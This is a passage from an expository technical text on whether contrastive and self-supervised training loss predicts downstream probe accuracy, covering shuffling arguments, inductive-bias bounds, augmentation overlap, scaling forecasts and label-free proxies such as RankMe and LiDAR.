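In the hypercube experiment, a useful and a useless representation had exactly the same contrastive loss. Saunshi and colleagues prove that whenever the augmentations are disjoint, every encoder has a counterpart whose loss is no higher but whose representation is nearly useless for a linear probe. Any proof that low loss leads to good accuracy therefore needs a further assumption. Some theorists restrict the function class, and under such a restriction a less flexible encoder can perform better. Others assume that views of different images overlap, in which case the loss is a fair guide to accuracy for any encoder.

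### The shuffling argument

The proof concerns $N$ equally common inputs, half with one label and half with the other. The augmentations are disjoint, and the representation has $d$ dimensions, where $d$ is small compared with $N$ (at most of the order of $N/\log N$). For any encoder, there is then another one with the same or a lower contrastive loss and

$$\text{probe error} \;\geq\; \frac{1}{2} - O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{d \log N}{N}}\right)$$

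The construction starts from any encoder and gives all views of an input the same vector, the average of their previous vectors. An unrestricted encoder can do this because no view belongs to two inputs. The loss is convex in the similarity scores, so averaging cannot raise it. The construction then shuffles the vectors among the inputs. The loss is an equally weighted average over all pairs of inputs, so shuffling only reorders its terms. But the labels stay with the inputs, so a vector that represented a dog may now represent a lorry.

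A counting argument shows that, for some shuffles, no linear classifier can get three quarters of the inputs right. With 1,000 inputs, there are about $2.7 \times 10^{299}$ ways to give half of them each label. A linear classifier on ten-dimensional vectors can produce at most about $2.7 \times 10^{23}$ different labellings. Even if we add every labelling that differs from one of these on up to a quarter of the inputs, the total is below $10^{268}$. Fewer than one shuffle in $10^{31}$ would therefore let any linear classifier get three quarters of the inputs right. Since nearly all arrangements are bad, something other than chance must explain why an encoder ends up with a good one.

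How close to chance the error gets depends on the sizes. The table puts numbers into the last inequality of the proof.

| Inputs | Dimensions | Some shuffle has an error of at least |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 128 | 38% |
| 50,000 | 1,024 | 17% |
| $2^{50}$ (the hypercube) | 20 | 49.9999% |

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and Saunshi and colleagues used 1,024 dimensions in their experiments on photographs. If those images were the whole population, divided into two equal classes, the proof would guarantee only a mediocre counterpart. It gives its full guarantee when $N$ counts all the photographs the encoder might be given.

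The averaging step fails when every vector must have length 1, as in SimCLR, because the average of several unit vectors is usually shorter. Here, Saunshi and colleagues assume that all images draw their augmentations from a common source, such as the same set of possible crops and colour changes. The new encoder then gives each view of image A the vector that the old encoder gave the view of image B with the same crop and colour change. This shuffles vectors between images without changing their lengths.

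Any guarantee that depends only on the data, the augmentations, the dimension and the value of the loss, and that never gets weaker as the loss falls, must allow for the bad counterpart's near-chance error. The good encoder has the same or a higher loss, so the guarantee must allow at least as much error for it, which makes the guarantee uninformative even when that encoder has perfect accuracy.

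### What a linear encoder has to keep

A linear encoder cannot shuffle its vectors freely, and Saunshi and colleagues use this to prove a bound of a different kind. They work with the spectral contrastive loss, a relative of the SimCLR loss that is easier to analyse:

$$L_{\text{spec}}(f) = -2\,\mathbb{E}\left[f(x)^\top f(x^+)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\left(f(x)^\top f(x^-)\right)^2\right]$$

The first term rewards similarity between two views of one input, and the second penalises similarity between unrelated views. On the hypercube, what matters is how much of each number's variance comes from the augmentation. In the proof this share appears as an eigenvalue:

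$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{\text{variance of the number's average over views}}{\text{variance of the number over all views}}$$

The augmentation does not change the ten numbers that determine the label. Both variances are 1, so $\lambda = 0$. For the other 40, the random shrinking factor averages 1/2 and its square averages 1/3, so $\lambda = 1 - (1/4)/(1/3) = 1/4$.

The best linear encoder keeps the numbers with the smallest eigenvalues. With ten outputs, it keeps exactly the ten useful numbers, and the 20 outputs in the experiment are more than enough for them. When an encoder can compute signs, eigenvalues no longer separate the useful numbers from the rest, because all 50 signs have an eigenvalue of 0.

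If the label is simply one of the $k$ useful numbers, the bound is

$$\text{probe error} \;\leq\; 32k\left(L_{\text{spec}}(f) - \min_{\text{linear } f^\star} L_{\text{spec}}(f^\star)\right)$$

The guarantee is relative to the best linear encoder, however far that encoder's loss is from the lowest any encoder could reach, so a model can have a high loss and still have a good guarantee. The loss is still useful for ranking linear encoders, but it can't be used to tell whether a nonlinear encoder with a lower loss is better.

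The constant in the bound is so large that, with ten useful numbers, a linear encoder has to come within about 0.0003 of the best linear loss before the bound guarantees an error below 10%. The bound also doesn't cover the label used in the experiment, which was the sign of a weighted sum. The general theorem has another term that grows with the part of the label a linear fit leaves unexplained. On the hypercube, that term alone exceeds 1 unless the fit explains more than 99.6% of the label's variation. For the sign of a sum of ten numbers with similar weights, the fit explains only about 64%. The eigenvalues explain the result better than the bound does. If the encoder keeps all ten numbers, a probe can compute any weighted sum of them.

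### Clusters that a model cannot split

In *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning*, HaoChen and Ma (2022) extend the argument from linear encoders, which few people want to use on photographs, to nonlinear ones. They represent all possible views as points in a graph and link two views if they can form a positive pair. Disjoint augmentations split this graph into a separate cluster for every input, which is far too many for a representation of reasonable size to keep apart. The extension relies on the fact that a given architecture may be unable to distinguish most of these clusters.

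A function implements a cluster if it outputs 1 for every view in the cluster and 0 for all others. Clusters $S_1, \dots, S_m$ are *minimal implementable clusters* for a function class if the class can implement all of them but cannot split any of them further. To make "cannot split" precise, HaoChen and Ma define, for a function $g$ and a cluster $S$,

$$Q_S(g) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{positive pairs in } S}\left[(g(x)-g(x^+))^2\right]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{independent pairs in } S}\left[(g(x)-g(x'))^2\right]}$$

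A function $g$ that divides $S$ into two groups with no positive pairs between them has $Q_S(g) = 0$. The theory requires $Q_S(g) \geq \beta$ for every cluster $S$ and every $g$ that a linear layer on top of the encoder can produce.

Let $\alpha$ be an upper limit on the chance that a positive pair crosses from one cluster to another, and let $P_{\min}$ and $P_{\max}$ be the shares of the data in the smallest and largest clusters. Suppose also that every cluster has a single label and that the representation has exactly $m$ dimensions. Then the encoder in the class with the lowest loss (a version of the spectral loss, with a sufficiently strong regularizer) allows a linear predictor with

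$$\text{squared error} \;\leq\; \frac{\alpha}{\beta} \cdot \frac{P_{\max}}{P_{\min} - \alpha}$$

With ten equal clusters, both shares are 0.1. If $\alpha$ is 0.001, the bound is about 0.01 when $\beta$ is 0.1 and about 0.51 when $\beta$ is 0.002. A wrong classification requires a squared error of at least 0.5, so the share of mistakes is at most twice the bound. That limit is 2% in the first case and 101% in the second, which guarantees nothing.

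The hypercube example shows why a richer class lowers $\beta$. If each cluster contains all the inputs that agree on the ten useful numbers, a linear function of the other 40 numbers has $Q_S(g) = 1/4$, the same as the eigenvalue above, while the sign of one of those numbers has $Q_S(g) = 0$. Since $\beta$ has to hold for every function in the class, adding functions can never raise it, and adding a single sign function here lowers it from 1/4 to 0.

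A function class can also be too limited. The corners of a square make four natural clusters, but no linear function is 1 at one corner and 0 at the other three. A linear function's values at two opposite corners have the same sum as its values at the other two, but here the sums would be 1 and 0. HaoChen and Ma avoid this problem with a more general theorem, which requires functions that vary little between views instead of functions that mark out single clusters. Two linear functions, one for each dimension of the square, can then replace the four that would mark out single corners.

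Their results for a slightly different hypercube show how much flexibility hurts. In this version, each irrelevant number shrinks by its own random factor between 1/2 and 1. The table uses 50 numbers, of which ten are useful.

| Label | Restricted class | Outputs with which it succeeds | Outputs up to which an unrestricted encoder can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the useful numbers | Linear | 10 | $2^{49}$ |
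| Anything the ten determine | One ReLU layer | 1,024 | $2^{40}$ |

"Can fail" means that some unrestricted encoder with the lowest possible loss is useless for the task. Training would not necessarily find that encoder. The second row may help explain the poor results of Saunshi and colleagues' two-layer network, which had only 20 outputs. The theorem covers one layer, a different loss and exactly 1,024 outputs, so it gives no guarantee for a network like theirs.

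The second row also contains a case where the more flexible encoder does better. Suppose the label is +1 when the first two useful numbers are equal and −1 otherwise. A probe on a linear encoder can only use a flat boundary through the original numbers, and no flat boundary gets more than three of the four combinations right. The ReLU layer with 1,024 outputs can solve the task perfectly. The linear encoder did so well in the original experiment partly because a linear function could compute the label.

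A third example distinguishes the effect of suitable design from that of low capacity. The label depends on a short run of $s$ numbers that can appear anywhere in a longer list of $d$. A convolutional network needs only $2^s$ outputs because it doesn't have to learn the pattern separately for each position, while a fully connected ReLU layer can fail with fewer than $d \times 2^{s-1}$. For a run of three in a list of 100, these numbers are 8 and 400.

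Capacity can also be limited without changing the architecture. HaoChen and Ma analyse smooth functions, whose output cannot change much between nearby inputs, and prove that these merge small clusters that lie close together. They note that weight decay tends to make networks smoother, which could explain why it improved the two-layer network's accuracy without changing its loss. However, the theorem gives a weak guarantee unless the groups are very narrow compared with the gaps between them. With ten groups, ten classes and a smoothness limit only as loose as the theorem requires, the bound on squared error is $4{,}000(\rho/\gamma)^2$, where $\rho$ is the width of a group and $\gamma$ the distance between groups. The bound falls below 0.5 only when each group is about a hundredth as wide as the gaps.

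### The test on CIFAR-10

HaoChen and Ma tried to check whether real networks are limited in this way. They trained four networks, each with $m$ outputs, on CIFAR-10, rescaled the outputs to be uncorrelated and equally large, and measured the average squared distance between two views of an image. A small distance means the network can divide the images into about $m$ groups with few positive pairs between groups.

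| Outputs ($m$) | ResNet-18 | ResNet-101 | Wide ResNet | Vision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.131 | 0.053 | 0.080 | 0.072 |
| 30 | 0.166 | 0.090 | 0.093 | 0.108 |
| 100 | 0.224 | 0.163 | 0.138 | 0.168 |
| 300 | 0.521 | 0.459 | 0.340 | 0.389 |

For ResNet-18, the score at 300 is four times the score at 10. HaoChen and Ma take this as support for their assumption that a network can separate a few large groups but cannot separate many small ones.

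The support is weak. Some increase was certain in advance, because one can always take the best 300 outputs and keep the ten that vary least between views, which can only lower the average. So only the size of the increase is informative, and the theory doesn't specify how large it should be. HaoChen and Ma call the test a "crude surrogate" for the condition that clusters cannot split further. The theory also requires the ten groups to match the ten classes, which the scores don't measure.

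ResNet-101, a deeper version of ResNet-18, has the lower score in every row. It is better at making ten groups, which should help, but also at making 300, which should hurt. The bound depends on the ratio $\alpha/\beta$, so a richer class does worse only if $\beta$ falls faster than $\alpha$. If we use the score at 10 as a proxy for $\alpha$ and the score at 300 as a proxy for $\beta$, the ratio is 0.25 for ResNet-18 and 0.12 for ResNet-101. Both the scores and the proxies are rough, but the result favours the larger network. The theory explains why limited capacity can help, but it doesn't imply that smaller networks are better.

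### When the loss does bound the error

Other theorists keep the encoder unrestricted and make stronger assumptions about the views. Bao, Nagano and Nozawa (2022), in *On the Surrogate Gap between Contrastive and Supervised Losses*, assume that a positive pair consists of two independent examples of the same class, such as photographs of two different dogs. Contrastive training then receives a good deal of information about the classes without seeing their names. Under this assumption, they prove that the contrastive loss limits the classification loss from above and below, where the classifier uses the average representation of each class as its weights:

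$$L_{\text{cont}} + \Delta_L \;\leq\; L_{\text{class}} \;\leq\; L_{\text{cont}} + \Delta_U$$

For $C$ equally common classes, $K$ negatives and representations of length at most $R$, the upper offset $\Delta_U$ is $\ln(C/K) + 2\ln\cosh(R^2)$. The distance between the two limits is

$$\Delta_U - \Delta_L = 4\ln\cosh(R^2) + 2\ln\left(1 + \frac{1}{K}\right)$$

More negatives narrow this gap, which fits the common finding that they improve accuracy. Earlier bounds of this type became very large as $K$ increased, and on CIFAR-10 two of them were infinite at 512 negatives. In that comparison, Bao and colleagues' bound was the closest to the measured classification loss.

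But the gap never closes. For representations of length 1, it shrinks to 1.74 nats, which is large compared with the loss of 2.30 from guessing among ten classes. If the contrastive losses of two encoders differ by less than 1.74, either could be the better classifier under the theorem. The losses of the linear encoder and the two-layer network on the hypercube differed by 0.095. A temperature of 0.5, which Saunshi and colleagues used for photographs, has the same effect as $R^2 = 2$ and widens the gap to 5.30 nats. So even where its assumption holds, the theorem is a better reason to train on the contrastive loss than to choose between two well-trained encoders by their loss.

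Bao and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption doesn't hold in ordinary practice. *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning* replaces it with a weaker one, that any two images of the same class are connected by a chain of images in which each shares a view with the next. Two images share a view if some augmentation of one is identical to some augmentation of the other, as might happen with close-ups of the tyres of two cars. If the encoder gives all views of an image nearly the same vector, then images that share a view must have similar vectors, and the chains extend this similarity to the whole class.

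The upper bound becomes

$$L_{\text{class}} \;\leq\; L_{\text{cont}} + 2D\varepsilon + 4\sqrt{\eta} + \frac{e}{\sqrt{M}}$$

after an adjustment of both losses for the number of candidates. Here $D$ is the radius of the largest class's graph (roughly, how many links separate its images), $\varepsilon$ is the greatest distance between two views of one image in the representation, $\eta$ is the chance that two views of an image have different labels, and $M$ is the number of negatives. With $D = 2$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $\eta = 0.01$ and 8,190 negatives, the additional terms come to 0.83 nats. There is a matching lower bound. If the views of each image agree perfectly, labels never change and negatives are unlimited, the two losses are equal, whatever the encoder's architecture.

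This is consistent with the shuffling argument. Without overlap there are no chains, so $D$ is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. The same work also describes a bad case in which all views of an image share one vector and the vectors of different images are scattered at random. The loss is then at its minimum, but accuracy is no better than guessing. The two theories differ on whether real augmentations overlap.

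### How much real views overlap

The most direct evidence is Saunshi and colleagues' identification test, in which a network could tell which of 5,000 images of the same class a view came from more than 99.5% of the time. They also prove what such accuracy implies for overlap. If the best possible identifier is wrong with probability $\tau$, then the eigenvalue that measures how well the graph of views hangs together satisfies

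$$\lambda_{d+1} \leq \frac{2\tau}{1 - d/N}$$

With $\tau = 0.005$, $N = 5{,}000$ and $d = 128$, this is about 0.0103. An influential 2021 guarantee by HaoChen, Ma and two colleagues divides the excess loss by the square of a difference between eigenvalues, and that difference can be no larger than this value. The guarantee therefore multiplies any excess loss by at least 9,500, before other constants. An encoder's loss would need to be within about 0.0001 of the lowest possible loss for the guarantee to be informative, and no trained network is likely to get that close.

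The theorem needs only one shared view per link in a chain, however rare, and a test with 99.5% accuracy does not rule out rare shared views. But the theorem also requires *every* pair of views of an image to lie within $\varepsilon$ of each other, while training lowers an average. If the shared views make up half a per cent of the total, an encoder can put them almost anywhere with very little increase in loss, and then the chain no longer keeps the class close together.

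The augmentation-overlap researchers offer evidence of their own from CIFAR-10, where they varied the strength of cropping.

| Share of the image that a crop keeps | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| 99% to 100% | 25% |
| 8% to 100% | 75% |
| 1% to 3% | 29% |

They also linked two images whenever some of their views were close together. With the weakest cropping, most images had no links. With the intermediate setting, 96.4% of the links joined images of the same class, and with the strongest, 87.6% joined images of different classes. This is what the theory predicts. However, they measured closeness in the representation of a pretrained network, because comparing images pixel by pixel reveals little about their content. Two close-ups of tyres count as linked if their representations are similar, even if the two cars can be clearly identified from the pixels. The experiment therefore measures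 the combined effect of the augmentations and the network's similarity measure, and the latter is an inductive bias.

More data should produce more overlap, but perhaps not quickly. *An Augmentation Overlap Theory* uses an idealised model, with random noise as the augmentation, to calculate how strong the noise must be to connect the images in a class. If images varied independently in 3,072 directions, one for each pixel value in a CIFAR-10 photograph, a million times more images would reduce the required strength by less than 1%. Real photographs vary in far fewer directions, so this overstates the difficulty, though nobody knows by how much.

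On balance, the identification test makes it hard to believe that exact overlap between views of different images explains the success of contrastive learning on CIFAR-10. Loss can still be a good guide to accuracy there. Identification was almost perfect under every set of augmentations that Saunshi and colleagues tried, yet the loss became unreliable only with weaker augmentations or hash pixels. Disjoint views therefore make it possible for accuracy to fall as the loss improves, but some other factor determines whether it does. A reasonable guess is that strong cropping and colour changes make an image's identity hard to read from simple cues, so every architecture has to use the shapes and textures that also distinguish the classes.

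### Where larger encoders do better

The best-known evidence that larger models do better comes from SimCLR, whose probe accuracy on ImageNet rose from 69.3% with a standard ResNet-50 to 76.5% with the largest encoder. Chen and colleagues used the full set of augmentations and stayed within one family of convolutional networks, so their comparison avoided the weak augmentations and mismatched designs of the reversal experiments. Their results show that a larger encoder can achieve higher probe accuracy, but not whether its contrastive loss was also lower, or by how much.

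The theory of limited capacity is consistent with this result. ImageNet has a thousand classes, and a network that is too small may be unable to separate them, just as a linear function cannot pick out one corner of a square. Extra capacity then lowers $\alpha$, and $\beta$ need not fall much as long as the network still finds it hard to split the classes into individual images. Extra capacity hurts when it makes a shortcut available, as it did when the Vision Transformer learned to compare hash pixels. We would therefore expect larger encoders to win when the task needs fine distinctions and the augmentations prevent easy ways of matching views. Smaller encoders should win when the useful features are simple and it is easy to tell which image a view came from.

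Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Trade-off between Universality and Label Efficiency of Representations from Contrastive Learning*, give another reason to expect more capacity to help. They model an input as a set of hidden features, only some of which the augmentations change. Under mild conditions, the encoder with the lowest loss ignores the features that the augmentations change. It encodes more of the stable features as the limit on the length of its representations rises, starting with those that vary most across the data. A tight limit can therefore exclude features that a later task needs.

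"Picks up" is a weak guarantee, however, because it means only that the representation depends on the feature in some way. A shuffled representation also depends on everything that identifies its input. Shi and colleagues therefore say that any useful guarantee about prediction needs further assumptions about the data and the encoder, and they prove their main results for linear encoders. They agree with Saunshi and colleagues that such assumptions are needed, although the two papers study different questions.

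Their experiments suggest one case where model size might matter. They pretrained an encoder on images similar to CIFAR-10, then added house numbers, traffic signs and small ImageNet pictures. Average accuracy on four datasets rose from 18.3% to 20.1%, but accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 88.5% to 76.4%. By their account, the more varied data made the encoder give less weight to the features useful for CIFAR-10, so the probe would have needed more labelled examples to use them. A larger encoder might have been able to represent all the features without giving any of them less weight. This is a conjecture, because the experiments changed the variety of the data but not the size of the model.

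## Choosing a measure to stand in for quality

People who train an encoder on unlabelled photographs cannot easily check whether its function class suits the augmentations, and few translation teams can pay professionals to rate every checkpoint. Instead, they use a proxy metric, a quantity that is easier to measure than quality itself, and usually choose the loss. Researchers have proposed several other proxies, and how well any of them works depends on the decision it is used to make.

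### Three uses of a proxy

A developer who monitors a single training run needs a proxy that moves with quality from one checkpoint to the next. A developer who chooses among finished models needs the one with the best proxy value to be the best in quality, or close to it. A useful measure of failure in that choice is regret, the quality of the best available model minus the quality of the chosen one. A developer who predicts quality at a larger scale needs a formula that converts the proxy into quality and still holds for models larger than any used to fit it.

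A proxy can suit one of these uses but not another. Ranking the three encoders that Saunshi and colleagues trained on the hypercube by loss puts them in exactly the wrong order, and choosing the one with the lowest loss would mean a regret of 25.4 points. The two lowest losses differ by less than the variation between runs, so only the linear encoder's place in the order is firm. Within each run, however, accuracy may well have risen as the loss fell.

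A measure's success at monitoring training is also easy to overrate, because almost anything that changes steadily during training correlates strongly with accuracy, including the number of steps completed. For example, *VISReg* (2026), which introduces a self-supervised method for images, reports such a correlation, −0.996, between the loss and probe accuracy in one training run of a large Vision Transformer.

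A failed run is a better test of a measure. In *LeAVJEPA* (2026), which trains on video with sound, giving one term of the loss too much weight left the linear probe near 13%, while smaller weights took it to roughly 65–70%. The spread of the representations, a common check for collapse, looked normal in the failed run, but the term for disagreement between views showed the problem by stopping at about 0.33 instead of falling towards 0.1.

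### Language models with equal loss

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, trained language models on artificial text for which they could calculate the lowest possible loss. The text came from a random grammar, a hidden Markov model (which produces words from a chain of hidden states) and OPT, an existing language model that they restricted to 2,000 tokens. The lowest possible losses were 3.196, 3.758 and 1.865 nats respectively. They trained the models to predict a masked word from the rest of the sentence, then tested them on other tasks, such as identifying the grammatical symbol behind part of a sentence. They could generate as much text as they wanted, so overfitting was not a concern.

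Accuracy on these tasks kept rising after the loss had converged. Larger models also did better than smaller ones with almost the same loss, by 6.9 points on the grammar text, 4.5 on the Markov text and 2.0 on the OPT text.

Two further models make it unlikely that the small remaining differences in loss matter a great deal, although Henighan and colleagues suggested that such differences do matter for images. The researchers trained one model with an added objective designed to worsen performance on the later tasks without raising the loss. The other model was a look-up table that represents a sentence as the list of true probabilities for each masked word. The accompanying table shows linear-probe results on two tasks with the grammar text.

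| Model | Pretraining loss | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Transformer, training meant to spoil the tasks | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Look-up table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The look-up table has no reducible loss but the worst accuracy, so the ordinary transformer's higher accuracy doesn't come from a better fit to the probabilities.

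Liu and colleagues found that flatness was a better guide among models at the loss floor. They measured it by the trace of the Hessian, which sums the loss's curvature along each parameter, so a low trace means a flat minimum. On a third grammar task, the transformer with ordinary training had a trace of 8.0 and an accuracy of 55.7%, while the spoiled one had a trace of 19.3 and an accuracy of 50.2%. As training continued after convergence, the trace also fell, while accuracy rose by 1.6 points on the grammar text and 4.0 on the Markov text.

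Their explanation starts from the irreducible loss, which remains because even a perfect model can't predict every word. Each batch of text therefore still moves the parameters a little, and they drift among solutions with the same loss. Liu and colleagues prove that for plain stochastic gradient descent with very small steps, this drift leads towards flatter solutions. A larger transformer can compute the same function as any smaller one, so its flattest solution is at least as flat as the smaller one's. The experiments used a different optimizer, AdamW, so the theorem makes the pattern plausible but does not strictly apply.

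Flatness has practical drawbacks as a proxy. It depends on how a model's parameters are arranged, and to compare models of different sizes, the researchers had to treat each small model as a large one with duplicated weights. They also note that real language models are too far from the loss floor for this kind of test. Their work doesn't show that flatness would be a better proxy than the loss in ordinary training, where models still differ in loss.

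More capacity helped these models, which is the opposite of the hypercube result, though in both cases training selects among solutions with the same loss. A developer therefore can't rely on a general rule of choosing the smaller or the larger model when their losses are equal.

### Forecasting from the pretraining loss

Since real language models are still well above their loss floor, developers often try to forecast task results from the loss. They usually fit a curve to results from small models and extend it. Lourie and colleagues' reanalysis showed that these forecasts often fail, and they add that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment can completely change the trend. One reason, according to *Capability Salience Vector* (2025), is that different pretraining data can give different task results for the same amount of computation.

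The problem also occurs outside ordinary text. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) trained transformers of up to 204 million parameters on chemical data. The loss fell steadily with more parameters and data, but in some settings it did not predict results on downstream tasks.

The best evidence for forecasting comes from methods that use more than the average loss. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network on published checkpoints to predict later accuracy from the losses on individual tokens and the accuracies measured so far. Across 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for logistic curves, and it also worked on model families that were not in its training data. But the method needs earlier measurements of task accuracy, so its results don't show that loss alone is enough. The average error is also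 weak evidence about the tasks that matter most, because tasks on which accuracy barely changes are easy to forecast and bring the average down.

*Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) predicts performance from training compute and input length, without using the loss. Its formula held across three orders of magnitude in compute for extended-context versions of the Llama-2 models.

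These results conflict less than they seem to. The simple law in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* fits accuracy at a fixed ratio of training tokens to parameters, while the failures that Lourie and colleagues describe appear when the setup changes. Forecasts seem reasonable within one fixed recipe when there are some measured accuracies to fit them to, but a curve from one project can't be relied on to work in another.

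### Alignment and uniformity

For self-supervised encoders, researchers have looked for measures that need no labels. Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, split the aim of the contrastive loss into two quantities, both lower for better encoders:

$$L_{\text{align}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\|f(x)-f(x^+)\|^2\right], \qquad L_{\text{uniform}} = \ln \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-2\|f(x)-f(y)\|^2}\right]$$

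Alignment is the average squared distance between the representations of two views of the same input. Uniformity compares unrelated inputs and is lowest when their representations, which have length 1, spread evenly over the sphere. An encoder that maps every input to one point scores 0 on both measures, which is the best possible alignment and the worst possible uniformity. On a circle, perfectly even spreading gives a uniformity of −1.58. Wang and Isola prove that, with unlimited negatives, the contrastive loss becomes a sum of two terms, where perfect alignment minimizes one and perfect uniformity minimizes the other.

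Unlike the loss, alignment and uniformity do not depend on the temperature or the number of negatives, so they can be used to compare encoders that differ in these settings. Wang and Isola computed both for 306 encoders trained on photographs for classification, 64 trained to support depth prediction, 45 trained on 100 ImageNet classes and 108 trained on sentences from books. The best encoders had low values of both. Wang and Isola showed this in plots, without a correlation coefficient, and the two values cannot be used to rank encoders when one has better alignment and another has better uniformity.

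Training on the two quantities alone gave better results than the contrastive loss for images but worse results for sentences. Accuracy was 74.6% versus 72.8% on 100 ImageNet classes, and 73.8% versus 77.5% on film reviews. Optimizing only one of the two quantities made representations worse.

### Measures based on rank

Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *RankMe*, count roughly how many directions the representations use. They stack the vectors for about 25,600 images into a matrix, compute its singular values $\sigma_k$ (the extent of the vectors along each independent direction) and take

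$$\text{RankMe} = \exp\left(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\right), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

Four equal singular values give 4, while four with shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 2.56. The idea is that a linear probe can't separate many classes if the vectors occupy only a few directions.

The RankMe researchers tested 110 ResNet-50 encoders, trained with five methods, on 11 datasets. Choosing training settings by RankMe instead of ImageNet labels lowered accuracy by less than half a point on average. The researchers state that high rank is necessary but not sufficient for good performance, and that RankMe should be used only to compare runs of the same method. Their correlation of more than 0.99 is between the rank on one dataset and the rank on another, not between rank and accuracy.

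Rank can be high for uninteresting reasons, such as random variation between views. Thilak, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR*, address this by treating each image as a class of its own and its views as the members. They compute the covariance $\Sigma_b$ of the images' average vectors and the covariance $\Sigma_w$ of views around those averages. LiDAR applies the RankMe formula, with eigenvalues in place of singular values, to

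$$\Sigma_w^{-1/2}\,\Sigma_b\,\Sigma_w^{-1/2}$$

Suppose that different images have a variance of 4 in each of two directions, and that views of one image have a variance of 0.1 in the first direction and 4 in the second. RankMe counts both directions. The second hardly helps to identify an image, so LiDAR weights the two 40 to 1 and gives 1.12.

Thilak and colleagues tested both measures on ImageNet. The table gives each measure's rank correlation (Kendall's τ) with probe accuracy, and the accuracy of the model chosen using that measure. I-JEPA and data2vec hide part of an image and train the encoder to predict the hidden part's representation. Both keep two copies of the encoder, and the LiDAR figures are for the "student", the copy that training adjusts directly.

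| Method and search | τ, RankMe | τ, LiDAR | Best model | RankMe's choice | LiDAR's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 0.50 | 0.82 | 59.1% | 56.5% | 58.9% |
| data2vec | 0.22 | 0.55 | 60.4% | 48.7% | 59.4% |
| I-JEPA, one setting varied at a time | 0.58 | 0.82 | 70.6% | 56.8% | 67.9% |
| I-JEPA, 20 random settings | 0.83 | 0.84 | 69.0% | 53.4% | 61.2% |

The last row shows why a high correlation isn't enough for choosing a model. RankMe ordered most of the models correctly, but the model it ranked highest was 15.6 points below the best. A variant computed on augmented images had the highest correlation, 0.90, and selected the same poor model. In this search, LiDAR worked better on the other copy of the encoder, the "teacher", where it selected a model with 66.9%. The student copy had been the better choice when settings varied one at a time, so a developer without labels has no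 obvious way to know which copy to use.

Thilak and colleagues report cases where LiDAR correlated negatively with accuracy, mainly for VICReg (a method without negative examples) with high-dimensional vectors. They also warn against using LiDAR to compare different methods, because each method defines its views differently. Hash pixels would probably also raise LiDAR without improving quality, since it increases with any feature that separates images and stays the same across views, as a hash does.

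### Results for 260 models

The creators of a measure usually test it under favourable conditions. In *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning*, Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen (2026) tested several measures on 260 published vision models and six datasets. They included two other measures for which lower values should be better. Intrinsic dimension estimates how many coordinates are needed to describe the surface the representations lie on. Self-Cluster runs from 0 for vectors spread evenly over a sphere to 1 for a single point, so it is closely related to uniformity. The table gives rank correlations with accuracy on CIFAR-100.

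| Models | RankMe | RankMe per dimension | Intrinsic dimension | Self-Cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 260 | 0.24 | −0.14 | −0.60 | −0.18 |
| 52 ConvNeXt | 0.82 | 0.27 | −0.81 | 0.13 |
| 63 RegNet | 0.90 | −0.54 | −0.56 | −0.33 |
| 64 ResNet | 0.84 | −0.42 | −0.06 | −0.76 |
| 55 Vision Transformer | 0.60 | 0.11 | −0.56 | −0.14 |
| 32 self-supervised | 0.23 | 0.61 | −0.69 | −0.81 |

RankMe appears to correlate weakly with quality across all models but strongly within each architecture. Dividing it by the length of the representation removes most of the correlation within architectures and sometimes reverses its sign. Much of RankMe's success may therefore arise because better models in a family tend to have longer representations, and that length is already given in the model's specification. The comparison somewhat disadvantages RankMe, because Arputharaj and colleagues pooled models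 from different methods and had to compute RankMe on the encoder's output, since published models rarely include the projection head.

Intrinsic dimension was the most consistent measure, but it failed for ResNets on four of the six datasets. Among the self-supervised models, Self-Cluster had correlations of −0.63 to −0.91 on five datasets, which is good support for Wang and Isola's emphasis on uniformity. Its correlation was not significant on the sixth, a set of satellite images. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 32 self-supervised models.

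### A training loss meant to track accuracy

*LeJEPA* (2025) takes a different approach by designing a loss that should be a good proxy from the start. The loss is

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{SIGReg}}$$

where $L_{\text{pred}}$ is the average squared distance of an image's views from the mean of its largest views. The SIGReg term projects the vectors onto many random directions and tests whether the values along each one follow a standard normal distribution. The reason for this target is a proof that, when nothing is known about later tasks, evenly spread normal representations minimise the worst-case error of a probe.

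Across runs with different learning rates, weight decay, training lengths and values of $\lambda$ (the weight on the SIGReg term), lower training loss went with higher probe accuracy, with a rank correlation of about 85%. Dividing the loss by $\lambda^{0.4}$ raised the correlation to nearly 99%. Some correction makes sense, because changing $\lambda$ changes the loss even if the encoder stays the same. For example, with a prediction term of 0.2 and a SIGReg term of 1, the loss is 0.24 when $\lambda$ is 0.05 and 0.28 when it is 0.1.

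However, the researchers chose the exponent 0.4 by its correlation with accuracy, which requires labels. The 99% figure is therefore a best case, and a fairer test would choose the exponent on some datasets and apply it to others. The plots also appear to treat each combination of architecture and dataset separately. This supports using the loss to choose settings for a given encoder, but not to choose between a ResNet and a Vision Transformer, where the contrastive loss had failed.

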